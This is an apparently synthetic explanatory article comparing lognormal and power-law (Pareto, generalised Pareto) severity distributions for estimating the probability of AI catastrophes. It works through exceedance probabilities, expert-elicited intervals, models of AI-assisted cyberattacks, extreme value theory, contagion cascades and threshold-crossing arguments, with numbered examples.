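# Lognormal and heavier-tailed distributions for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe

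## Severity, probability and heavy tails

In a quantitative risk analysis of artificial intelligence (AI), the analyst starts with a scenario, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or an AI system escaping human control, and estimates how likely it is and how many deaths or how much financial loss it would cause. The same attack might kill nobody, a hundred people or a hundred thousand, so the analyst usually describes severity with a probability distribution instead of a single number. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the severity follows a bell curve. Critics suspect that it understates the probability of the worst outcomes. Some of them prefer a power law, whose tail thins out more slowly at very large severities, and others would stop relying on a single distribution.

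No study appears to have fitted both a lognormal and a power law to AI catastrophes. There is no record of such catastrophes to fit, so much of the evidence comes from wars, terrorist attacks, cyber losses and surveys of forecasters.

### How often, how bad and how sure

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk by three questions that textbooks still repeat: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by damage because the product doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from a frequent mishap. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certain death of one person both come to one expected death. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) adds that the average loss is not enough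 for a decision maker who cares more about the extremes than about the average.

A probability distribution in a risk analysis can describe the frequency of events, usually stated as a rate per year, the severity of the harm if an event happens, or the analyst's uncertainty about a probability. Paté-Cornell illustrates this last use with a die. If the die is fair, the chance of a six is one in six and only the throw is uncertain. If the die may be loaded, the analyst is also uncertain about the chance of a six.

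Estimates of the probability of unprecedented events can be extremely uncertain. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published estimates for such hazards, which threaten human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. In one case, two groups of researchers applied the same simple model to the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory research on influenza, and their probabilities differed by a factor of more than ten million.

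Uncertainty about a disaster's rate can also change its long-run probability, even when the probability for next year is about the same. Suppose one analyst is sure that a disaster happens about once in twenty years on average. Another thinks it equally likely that the true rate is one in ten years or one in a thousand. Both should put next year's chance at about one in twenty. Over a century, the first analyst should put the chance of at least one disaster at 99%, but the second should put it at only about 55%, because the true rate may be the lower one. This is one reason Kaplan and Garrick wanted a family of risk curves rather than a single curve, which would leave out the analyst's uncertainty about the curve itself.

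In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) also define risk by likelihood and severity. They suggest grading severity on a scale that might run from ten deaths to ten million. They found no consensus on how to estimate likelihood or severity.

### From a yearly rate to the chance of a large loss

The exceedance probability is the probability that severity is greater than a stated amount. Kaplan and Garrick calculate it from a list of scenarios by ordering them by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The running total at each level of damage is the probability of at least that much damage. A plot of these totals is a staircase, and a smooth line through it is called the risk curve, or exceedance curve. Statisticians call it the complementary cumulative distribution function.

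A severity distribution applies only once an event has happened, so the analyst still has to bring in the rate. Write λ for the average number of events per year and P(X > x) for the probability that one event's severity X exceeds a threshold x. Then λ × P(X > x) is the average yearly number of events above the threshold. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one such event in a year is

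1 − e^(−λ × P(X > x)),

which is almost the same as λ × P(X > x) when that product is small.

If an event happens once in fifty years on average (λ = 0.02) and one such event in twenty kills more than a million people, the probability of an event that deadly is about 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand, each year. Over a century at the same rate, the probability is about 9.5%.

The rate and the severity distribution must be based on the same set of events. If the analyst includes minor incidents, the rate might rise to two a year, but the share of incidents that kill more than a million people falls to one in 2,000, so the yearly chance of such an incident stays the same. If the analyst takes the rate from a list that includes minor incidents and the share from one that doesn't, or the reverse, the answer will be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

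### The lognormal and the Pareto distribution

For a lognormal severity the exceedance probability is

P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ) / σ).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of severity, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. The median severity is e^μ. The formula converts the threshold's distance above the median, measured on a logarithmic scale in units of σ, into the probability that a draw from the bell curve lands at least that far above its mean. Analysts commonly choose μ and σ by fitting the curve to a range that an expert has judged plausible.

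For a given median, the probability of an extreme death toll depends on σ. With a median of 1,000 deaths and σ = 2, the 90% interval (5th to 95th percentile) runs from about 37 deaths to 27,000, and the chance of more than a million deaths is about one in 3,600. With σ = 4, the interval runs from one or two deaths to 720,000, and the chance of more than a million rises to about one in 24.

The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto introduced in the 1890s to describe incomes. Its exceedance probability is

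P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α), for x at or above x_min.

The tail index α sets how fast the tail thins out. A tenfold rise in severity divides the exceedance probability by 10 to the power α, so a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 1 and the smallest event on the list kills 1,000 people, one event in ten kills more than 10,000 and one in a thousand kills more than a million. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, calls this property scale-free, meaning that the curve has the same shape at thousands as at millions. The formula breaks down near zero, so it needs a lower limit, x_min. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, note that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and that more often only the tail does.

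Papers define α differently. Mitzenmacher, in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, uses it as above, for the exponent of the exceedance curve. Clauset and colleagues, and Newman, use it for the exponent of the probability density, the curve whose area gives probabilities. That exponent is larger by one, so Newman's exponent of 1.80 for the intensity of wars corresponds to a tail index of 0.80.

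That difference matters because a power law with a tail index of 1 or below has no finite mean. Any actual list of wars has an average, but as Newman explains, that average is no guide to the next list, because occasionally a single huge event outweighs everything before it. A lognormal always has a finite mean, e^(μ + σ²/2), but that mean can still depend heavily on impossibly large outcomes. With a median of 1,000 deaths and σ = 4, the mean is about three million deaths, and half of that mean comes from outcomes with more than 8.9 billion deaths, which is more than the world's population.

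Deaths cannot exceed the human population, but neither formula includes this limit. The risk curves that Kaplan and Garrick describe bend downwards on logarithmic axes towards a maximum possible damage. An analyst who uses either formula for deaths has to cut it off at the population limit or accept some probability for impossible outcomes.

### Heavy tails and the word "eventually"

Both distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning their tails fall more slowly than any exponential curve. Under an exponential, adding a fixed amount of harm always divides the exceedance probability by the same factor. If every extra 1,000 deaths halved it, going from 1,000 deaths to 21,000 would divide it by about a million. Under a power law, multiplying the harm by a fixed number always divides the probability by the same factor. With α = 1, going from 1,000 deaths to 21,000 divides it by only 21. Beard and colleagues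 cite an estimate of catastrophic risk from influenza pandemics that assumes an exponential, and estimates for biological attacks and solar flares that assume power laws.

The lognormal is heavy-tailed, though people arguing for a power law sometimes mistakenly call it thin-tailed. Its tail does eventually become thinner than any power law's, however large the lognormal's σ or the power law's α. This is because the logarithm of the exceedance probability falls in proportion to ln x for a Pareto distribution but, far out in the tail, roughly in proportion to (ln x)² for a lognormal, and (ln x)² eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of ln x.

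The slope of the exceedance curve on logarithmic axes makes this easier to follow. With the minus sign removed, this slope is the local tail index:

local tail index at x = − d ln P(X > x) / d ln x.

The local tail index at a given severity is the index a power law would need to fall as fast as the exceedance curve does there. For a Pareto distribution it equals α everywhere, so the curve is a straight line on log-log axes. For a lognormal it rises with severity, so the curve bends downwards. Far above the median, the lognormal's index is roughly (ln x − μ) / σ², so a large σ makes the bend very gradual.

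The values below are for lognormals with a median of 1,000 deaths.

| Severity | Local tail index, σ = 2 | Local tail index, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 million deaths | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| 8 billion deaths | 4.0 | 1.05 |

At a million deaths, the wider lognormal falls more slowly than a power law with α = 1, and it continues to do so until about 3.4 billion deaths, roughly two-fifths of the people alive. More generally, Mitzenmacher notes that a lognormal with a large σ can look like a straight line on logarithmic axes over several orders of magnitude. Someone with a modest amount of data from that range could easily mistake it for a power law.

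The curves cross only beyond the point where their slopes match. If a power law with α = 1 and each of these lognormals have an exceedance probability of one half at 1,000 deaths, the lognormal with σ = 2 then stays above the power law until around 460,000 deaths. The one with σ = 4 stays above it until about 7,000 trillion deaths, several hundred thousand times the number of people alive. The power law eventually exceeds both lognormals, but the σ = 4 lognormal gives a higher exceedance probability for every possible death toll above 1,000.

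The probability a distribution assigns to the worst outcomes therefore depends not only on its type but also on σ or α, the point at which the two curves agree, and the severity in question.

The severity threshold is easy to leave out, because "catastrophe" has no fixed size. Some studies set the threshold at one million deaths and others at the death of a tenth of humanity, now more than 800 million people. Beard and colleagues found in their review that some estimates were for human extinction, some were for the collapse of civilisation or a global catastrophe, and some did not specify a severity. Raising the threshold from one million deaths to 800 million divides the exceedance probability by 800 under a power law with α = 1, and by about 28 if α is 0.5. Two forecasters who report a 5% and a 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe may therefore hold the same view of the risk and differ only in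 their thresholds. Probabilities of catastrophe can be compared only if their thresholds and time periods are stated.

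## The case for the lognormal

An analyst can fit a lognormal distribution to a kind of harm that has never occurred, using only two numbers from an expert. Writers on cybersecurity recommend the method to companies, and several tools for rough estimation include it. Its supporters also argue that the size of many harms should be roughly lognormal because it is the product of several factors.

### From a written scenario to a distribution

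The analyst first has to define the event. "An AI disaster" is too vague, since one expert may picture a factory accident and another a pandemic. "An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure that kills at least one person" is better. The definition requires at least one death because a lognormal severity is never zero. The analyst must either leave attacks that kill nobody out of the yearly rate or give them a separate probability.

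The analyst then asks an expert for a 90% interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, for the number of deaths in one such event. Suppose the answer is 100 to 1,000,000.

To turn this interval into a lognormal, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of both ends. The point halfway between the logarithms is μ. The distance between them, divided by 3.29, is σ, because the middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. Varonis' *Practical Cyber Threat Cost Analysis*, a guide from a security software company, presents these steps as part of the consultant Douglas Hubbard's approach to risk. For the example,

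μ = (ln 100 + ln 1,000,000) / 2 = (4.61 + 13.82) / 2 = 9.21

σ = (ln 1,000,000 − ln 100) / 3.29 = 9.21 / 3.29 = 2.80.

The median is e^9.21, or 10,000 deaths, which is a hundred times the bottom of the interval and a hundredth of the top.

The formula from the previous section then gives the exceedance probabilities.

| Deaths | Chance that one event kills more |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 5 |
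| 1 million | 1 in 20 |
| 10 million | 1 in 150 |
| 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 800 million | 1 in 36,000 |

If such an event happens once in fifty years on average, the annual chance of one that kills more than 10 million people is about one in 7,300.

The expert put 5% of the probability beyond a million deaths but gave no opinion on how that 5% is divided. The last three rows come from the shape of the lognormal.

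### Why the mean is fifty times the median

The mean of the example is e^(μ + σ²/2), or 10,000 × e^3.92, which is about 500,000 deaths. It is far above the median of 10,000 because large outcomes raise the average much more than small ones lower it. The distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so a death toll of 1,000, a tenth of the median, is as likely as one of 100,000, ten times the median. Those two tolls average 50,500, about five times the median. Tolls of 100 and 1,000,000 are also as likely as each other, and they average about 500,000. The gap between the mean and the median grows quickly with σ.

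Only about 8% of events in the example kill more people than the mean. Events inside the 90% interval contribute only 12% of the mean, and nearly all the rest comes from the one event in twenty that kills more than a million people. Half of the mean comes from the one event in 390 that kills more than about 25 million. An analyst who reports only the expected number of deaths is therefore mostly reporting on a part of the curve that the expert never described.

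The stated confidence matters as much as the endpoints. If the expert had been only 80% sure that the number lies between 100 and 1,000,000, the divisor would be 2.56 instead of 3.29 and σ would be 3.59. The median would still be 10,000, but the mean would rise from 500,000 to about 6.4 million.

### Who recommends it, and why

In *How to measure anything in cybersecurity risk*, Hubbard and Seiersen (2016) use lognormal distributions in Monte Carlo simulations to build exceedance curves for a company's losses. The simulations draw thousands of random values and combine them. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes a similar calculation for attacks on software vulnerabilities. It fits a lognormal to the median and 95th percentile of losses in each industry, then combines the fitted distribution with the expected number of incidents.

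Estimation tools make the lognormal easy to use. In Squiggle, a programming language for uncertain quantities, typing "to" between two numbers creates a lognormal whose 90% interval runs from the first to the second. Guesstimate's *Input Types*, a help page for a spreadsheet that handles ranges, recommends a lognormal for values that must be positive and are probably towards the low end of the range but could be much higher. It recommends a normal distribution when values near the centre are more likely, and a uniform one when the user is certain that the value lies inside the range. Neither works for the example, because a normal distribution with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000,000 gives almost a 5% chance of a negative number of deaths, and a uniform one rules out anything above a million.

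The lognormal is popular partly because it needs so little information. Analytica's *Log-normal distribution*, a page from the manual of a modelling program, shows that a median and a 95th percentile determine the whole curve. In the example, they give the same σ of 2.80 as the interval does. However, two numbers also determine a Pareto distribution, so an exact match with the expert's interval is no evidence that harm is lognormal.

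A third number, the expert's central estimate, can provide a weak test of whether the lognormal fits. Vivarium's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide to a simulation framework for health research, suggests the lognormal for a positive quantity whose central estimate is close to the geometric mean of its interval, which is the square root of the product of the two ends. In the example, the geometric mean is 10,000. If the expert thinks a typical event would kill 1,000 people, the lognormal doesn't match the expert's beliefs.

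Supporters also point out that people can often judge unfamiliar quantities only to the nearest power of ten. An expert may have reason to expect thousands of deaths rather than millions, but probably can't distinguish 40,000 from 60,000. The events can also be far outside past experience. One example is a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid. Matthew van der Merwe examines whether AI could enable such attacks in a July 2026 report listed in *Threat Modeling*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). To count as catastrophic, an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, causing ten thousand times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid so far.

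A logarithmic scale suits this kind of judgement because an error of a factor of ten is the same size in either direction. But this argument is about how people estimate, and someone can think in powers of ten and still believe that severity follows a power law.

A more mathematical advantage of the lognormal is that all its moments (the averages of severity, its square, its cube and so on) are finite, so an analyst can always calculate an expected loss. Under the heaviest power laws, the expected loss is infinite. Estimating the lognormal's expected loss by simulation can still require many samples. In the example, the standard deviation of severity is about fifty times the mean, so the average of 10,000 simulated events has a standard error of about half the true mean. Reducing that error to a tenth of the mean takes about 250,000 events.

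Even supporters of the lognormal doubt that it fits the worst cases. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* accepts that the lognormal "understates the extreme tail" of cyber losses. In an appendix, Hubbard and Seiersen recommend a power law when the analyst wants to ensure that rare catastrophes get "nontrivial probabilities". Their examples include earthquakes, epidemics and power outages. So their support for the lognormal as a model of company losses doesn't extend to AI catastrophes.

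### Harm as a product of factors

The arguments so far are mostly about convenience. A better reason to expect a lognormal is that harm is often a product of several factors. For example, the damage from a wave of cyberattacks depends on the number of targets, the share of attacks that succeed and the loss per victim. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) breaks down $500 billion of yearly global cybercrime losses in this way. For fraud by email and other deception, it multiplies a volume of 2 million by a rate of 0.17 and a loss of $250,000 to get $85 billion. The paper presents these numbers as illustrations, not findings, and warns against basing decisions about releasing AI systems on them.

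The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, provided none of them dominates and their variances are finite. The product therefore tends towards a lognormal. Wolfram's documentation for the distribution traces this observation to the statistician Francis Galton in the 1870s.

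If the factors are independent, the squares of their log standard deviations add up:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

Suppose harm is the product of three independent lognormal factors, and the top of each factor's 90% interval is 200 times the bottom. The top of the 90% interval for total harm is then about 10,000 times the bottom, as in the example. Multiplying the three ranges would give eight million, which is too wide because the factors are unlikely to be all high or all low at once.

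### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most relevant models of this kind estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine of them, for scenarios ranging from fraud by amateurs to espionage by governments. In each model, expected yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The success probability is itself a product, because the attacker has to complete a series of steps.

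The team first estimated each factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using past incidents and published statistics. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete a given task from one of two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts estimated these changes for one scenario, the extortion of small businesses. For each factor and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised their estimates. With ten risk factors (counting the separate steps of an attack) and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

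For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total damage differed by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons. The results for the other eight scenarios are therefore much less certain than readers might assume from the detail of the models.

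Although the models multiply factors, they don't use lognormals. Murray and colleagues fitted beta distributions, which lie between 0 and 1, to the probabilities. For quantities they used PERT distributions, which are beta distributions stretched between a minimum and a maximum. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper on the method, mentions the lognormal as an option for costs but uses a single family for simplicity. It also favours beta distributions because their limits prevent impossible values. But a PERT distribution gives no probability to damage above its maximum, so if an analyst sets the maximum too low, the model will exclude some possible catastrophes.

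In seven of the nine scenarios, modeled expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of 2025 than without AI. In almost all of them, the spread of the estimates also grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Spread can grow just because all the damage estimates go up, so for the scenario with human experts, the team also rescaled the distributions to remove this effect. The tails still got heavier with capability. The simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern. The evidence is limited to nine people and one scenario, but it suggests that a σ chosen for today's attacks may be too small for attacks with more capable AI.

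The spread also affected the estimates of expected damage. In two scenarios, expected damage fell when attackers got the best AI systems of 2025. The simulated experts thought these systems might slow skilled attackers down, but the experts also often gave much narrower and more symmetrical intervals for attackers with AI than for those without. These intervals lowered the mean, much as a smaller σ lowers the mean of a lognormal with the same median.

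The models are also limited because the experts' intervals describe uncertainty about average damage, whereas the range of 100 to 1,000,000 deaths in the earlier example describes how much damage could vary between events. Murray and colleagues think that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, in which rare disasters account for much of the expected harm. They suggest modelling such tails separately, and note that decision makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given loss rather than the expected loss.

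In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 report, John Halstead and Luca Righetti asked experts for such a probability, the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. The median answer roughly tripled, and the median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, if AI that helps attackers develop such worms was widely available. The sample was small, and Halstead and Righetti stress that the estimates are very uncertain.

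The nine models also rely heavily on two benchmarks. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the models with replies to critics, the developers concede that this is probably the models' main limitation. Some of their experts thought the benchmark task they were given had little to do with the attack step they had to estimate.

### When the product argument fails

The formula for adding up σ² depends on the factors being independent, and for AI they probably aren't. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, says that most current models assume independent parameters and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one part of a cyberattack is likely to be good at others. Attackers may also make more attempts when they expect more of them to succeed, a connection that *A Methodology for Quantitative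 AI Risk Modeling* leaves out.

If n factors have the same log standard deviation s, and the logarithms of every two of them have a correlation of ρ, then

σ² = n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

With three factors and a correlation of 0.5, σ² is twice what it would be if the factors were independent. In the example, σ rises from 2.80 to about 3.96. The chance of more than a million deaths rises from 5% to 12%, and the chance of more than 100 million rises from 0.05% to 1%. The product of these factors is still lognormal, but an analyst who assumed independence would greatly underestimate the probability of extreme outcomes.

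This problem arises when the analyst builds the total from separate factors. An expert who gives an interval for total harm, as in the original example, should already have accounted for any dependence. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking for every estimate at a stated level of AI capability, and by taking all the factors in each simulated outcome from the same expert. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas, functions that link separate distributions, as another way to represent dependence. But a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about these correlations can defeat the purpose of including them.

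Even when the factors are independent, the central limit theorem needs many more of them to approximate the tail of the distribution well than to approximate the middle. Suppose that sixteen independent factors each either double or halve a harm of 10,000 deaths, with equal probability. The σ of the product is 2.77, almost the same as in the example. Suppose instead that each factor follows a Pareto distribution, scaled so that its logarithm has the same mean and standard deviation as before. Each factor then has a tail index of about 1.44. The table compares both products with the lognormal approximation from the theorem.

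| Deaths | Chance of more, doubling or halving | Chance of more, lognormal | Chance of more, Pareto factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 10.5% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| 82 million | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 300 |
| 656 million | none | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,500 |

The lognormal is a good approximation to both products at 320,000 deaths. At 656 million deaths, it gives some probability to an outcome that the doubling factors can't produce, since sixteen doublings of 10,000 come to about 655 million. For the Pareto factors, it underestimates the probability of that outcome by a factor of about twenty. Adding more factors would make the lognormal accurate at higher death tolls, but it would still be wrong at high enough ones.

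The cyberattack models have only four main factors. The success probability can't exceed 1, which limits how much it can add to the total. Damage per attack has no obvious limit, and Murray and colleagues suspect its tail is fat. If that tail follows a power law and the other factors are independent of it and have thinner tails, the total has a power-law tail with the same index.

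## The case for power-law tails

Murray and colleagues only suspect that damage per attack has a fat tail, so an analyst who wants to use a power law needs a reason to expect one. Some advocates point to processes that occasionally turn a small event into an enormous one, such as contagion or a system tipping into a new state. Others argue that nobody knows σ well enough to trust the tiny probabilities a lognormal gives to the worst outcomes. Power-law models often rely on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest observations, although its main theorem on tails doesn't favour power laws over lognormals.

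### Modelling the tail separately

In the running example, a single lognormal covers everything from a hundred deaths to billions, so an expert's beliefs about ordinary attacks determine the probability of the very worst ones. The peaks-over-threshold method removes this link. The analyst picks a high threshold u, keeps any suitable distribution for smaller events, and describes the excess above u with a generalised Pareto distribution:

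P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail index α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, severity has a maximum.

The method relies on a theorem that Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s and that *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) states formally. The theorem applies when the distribution of the largest of N independent events, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a limiting shape as N grows. Most textbook distributions meet this condition. When it holds, the distribution of excesses over a threshold u approaches a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises.

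The limit depends only on the largest events, so the theorem supports modelling the tail separately. Two distributions can differ completely below u and still have the same ξ. If an analyst fits one curve to all incidents, the many small ones determine the shape of the fitted tail. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the method to estimate losses so large that few observations reach them, and notes that the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the generalised Pareto fits the data above the chosen threshold.

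The largest cyberattacks may also have different causes from smaller ones. In a model from *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), attackers who want money go for peripheral targets, while a few who want to cause harm attack shared infrastructure. Past incidents come mostly from attackers who want money, so they provide little evidence about systemic attacks, and a longer record of the same kind wouldn't help. An analyst who fits a generalised Pareto to the largest of these incidents could still fail to account for catastrophic attacks.

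The lognormal meets the theorem's condition with ξ = 0, so the theorem is not an argument against it. However, the lognormal approaches that limit very slowly. Piterbarg (2020) points out in *On accompanying measures and asymptotic expansions in limit theorems for maximum* that it belongs to a class of distributions whose maxima converge to the standard limit at only a logarithmic rate. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) warns that slow convergence can cause severe errors when analysts extrapolate beyond their data.

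*Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) describes a better approximation for finite thresholds. Its shape parameter ξ is the slope, at the threshold u, of the ratio of the exceedance probability to the probability density. In the running example, ξ is then about 1.2 at a threshold of one million deaths, 0.7 at 100 million and 0.5 at 8 billion. Someone with plenty of data on events above a million deaths would therefore tend to find a power law with a tail index of about 0.9, even if every event came from the lognormal. So advocates of a power law need a process that would produce one, as well as a good fit.

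### Cascades and contagion

The product argument for the lognormal assumes a fixed list of factors, but the number of steps in a contagion isn't fixed, because each infected computer can infect others, which can infect more.

Suppose a worm starts on one computer, and each infected computer infects R others on average, with the number following a Poisson distribution. If R is exactly 1, the chance that the outbreak reaches at least n computers is about 0.8/√n for large n. This is a power law with a tail index of 0.5, and about one outbreak in 125 reaches 10,000 computers. If R is 0.9, the power law holds only up to about 200 computers. Beyond that, the probability falls exponentially, and an outbreak of 10,000 is practically impossible. If R is 0.99, the cutoff moves to about 20,000. If R is above 1, some outbreaks continue until they run out of targets, which produces a cluster of very large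 events instead of a power law.

Contagion therefore produces a power law over a wide range of sizes only when R is close to 1. An attacker would want a higher R and a defender a lower one, and there is no obvious reason for R to end up near 1.

Researchers have found similar cascades among AI agents. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) studied groups of language-model agents that delegate tasks to one another and contradict one another's answers. Cascade sizes followed truncated power laws, which fall off faster than pure power laws at large sizes, with exponents between 2 and 3. These fitted significantly better than a lognormal or a pure power law. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) examined MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, and estimated an exponent of 2.57, or a tail index of 1.57, for the larger cascades. The power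 law fitted these only marginally better than a lognormal, and the comparison with a truncated power law was inconclusive.

Both studies measured activity among agents, not harm. A long argument between agents may do no damage, while a single wrong instruction to a power plant could kill people.

### Systems near a threshold

A system can also produce a heavy tail when a small change in some condition has a very large effect. A well-known example comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, discusses a formula for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

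warming = 1.2°C / (1 − g).

Here g is the strength of feedback, the extent to which warming causes more warming. As g approaches 1, warming grows without limit. Warming exceeds s degrees only if g is within 1.2/s of 1, so doubling s halves the width of this range and roughly halves the probability of exceeding s. Warming therefore has a power-law tail with an index of 1, even if uncertainty about g follows a bell curve.

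Small errors in g matter a lot in this range. Weitzman starts with a 5% chance of more than 7°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. He then adds 0.067 to g for greenhouse gases that warming might release from soils, which raises these thresholds to 11.5°C and 22.6°C at the same probabilities. He calls such estimates extremely crude.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies similar reasoning to AI. In the model, a control parameter c varies randomly and has a critical threshold c\*. The parameter might be the computing power used in training, the system's degree of agency or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards, and Perrier calls the choice an open question.

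The argument goes as follows:

1. Below c\*, the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above c\*, it jumps to a new state x.
2. The parameter has some probability of being on either side of c\*, so random variation can push the system over.
3. Near the threshold, x is proportional to a power of the distance c − c\*. The exponent may be −m or +m.
4. Damage is proportional to x^p, so the probability of damage above y equals the probability that c lies in a certain range.
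5. Perrier concludes that damage has a Pareto-like tail, and describes it with a generalised Pareto distribution.

The conclusion depends on the sign of the exponent in step 3. If it is negative, x becomes infinite at the threshold. Damage then exceeds y only when c lies just above c\*, in a band whose width is proportional to y^(−1/(mp)). The probability that c falls in a narrow band is roughly proportional to the band's width, so damage has a power-law tail with index 1/(mp), whatever the distribution of c farther from the threshold. The climate argument is the case m = p = 1. Perrier's theorem also assumes that x becomes infinite in this way, but it places c beyond the narrow band, which can't be right if damage is greatest next to the threshold.

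In Perrier's worked example, a type of tipping point called a fold, the exponent is +1/2. The new state starts near zero and grows with the square root of the distance from the threshold, so damage is small just past it. Large damage requires c to be far above c\*, where a formula for values near the threshold may no longer apply. If p = 1 and c is normally distributed, the chance of damage above y falls about as fast as the chance that a normal variable exceeds y², so damage has a thinner tail than c. Perrier gets a generalised Pareto only "for a suitable tail" of the control parameter, which assumes a heavy tail to begin with.

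Ordinary variation in a parameter can produce a power-law distribution of damage if damage increases without limit as the parameter falls toward a threshold. Perrier doesn't show that any AI system has such a threshold, and the paper contains no data.

### Two models that assume a heavy tail

Other papers choose a heavy tail without deriving it. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing a distribution from a similar process that doesn't use AI. The analyst then adds a small probability ε that the outcome comes from a heavy-tailed distribution such as a generalised Pareto:

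P(T > t) = (1 − ε) × P(borrowed > t) + ε × P(extreme > t).

Experts choose ε and ξ, and the analyst revises them as data on the AI system arrive. For very large t, the borrowed distribution contributes almost nothing, so the estimate depends on the experts' choices of ε and ξ and on the scale β.

Suppose an analyst uses the lognormal of the running example as the borrowed distribution, sets ε to 1% and gives the extreme draws a scale of one million deaths. With ξ = 1, the chance that an event kills more than 8 billion people roughly triples, from 0.6 to 1.8 in a million. With ξ = 1.5, it rises to about 20 in a million. In both cases, the chance of more than a million deaths increases only from 5% to about 5.5%, so an expert could not choose between the two values of ξ by checking the model against beliefs about events of up to a million deaths.

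Perrier's only example is an imaginary delivery company. In one version of the simulation, using AI at all three stages, from forecasting to delivery, lowers the average cost or delay from 13.0 to 11.8 but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. This can't be evidence that AI makes tails heavier, because Perrier built rare failures into the AI version. One of these failures, the "extreme" forecasting error, doesn't work as intended, since it averages only 3.7 while ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10. An appendix suggests checking the chosen distributions against samples from a language model, but these would be more opinions, not records of actual failures.

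*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a regulator that receives more reports of AI risks than it can handle. Each report has a potential damage drawn from a Pareto distribution and a handling cost drawn from a lognormal. The units are arbitrary.

| Source of reports | Reports per month | Tail index of damage | Scale of damage | Median handling cost |
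|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 25 | 3 | 100 | 4.5 |
| Crowdsourcing | 12 | 2 | 200 | 7.4 |
| Experts | 5 | 1.5 | 500 | 20 |

The reports that the simulated regulator handled had an average potential damage of 559 when it dealt with the highest-priority reports first, compared with 181 when it took them in order of arrival. The size of this advantage depends on the parameters, because a regulator gains more from finding the worst reports first when the assumed tail is heavier.

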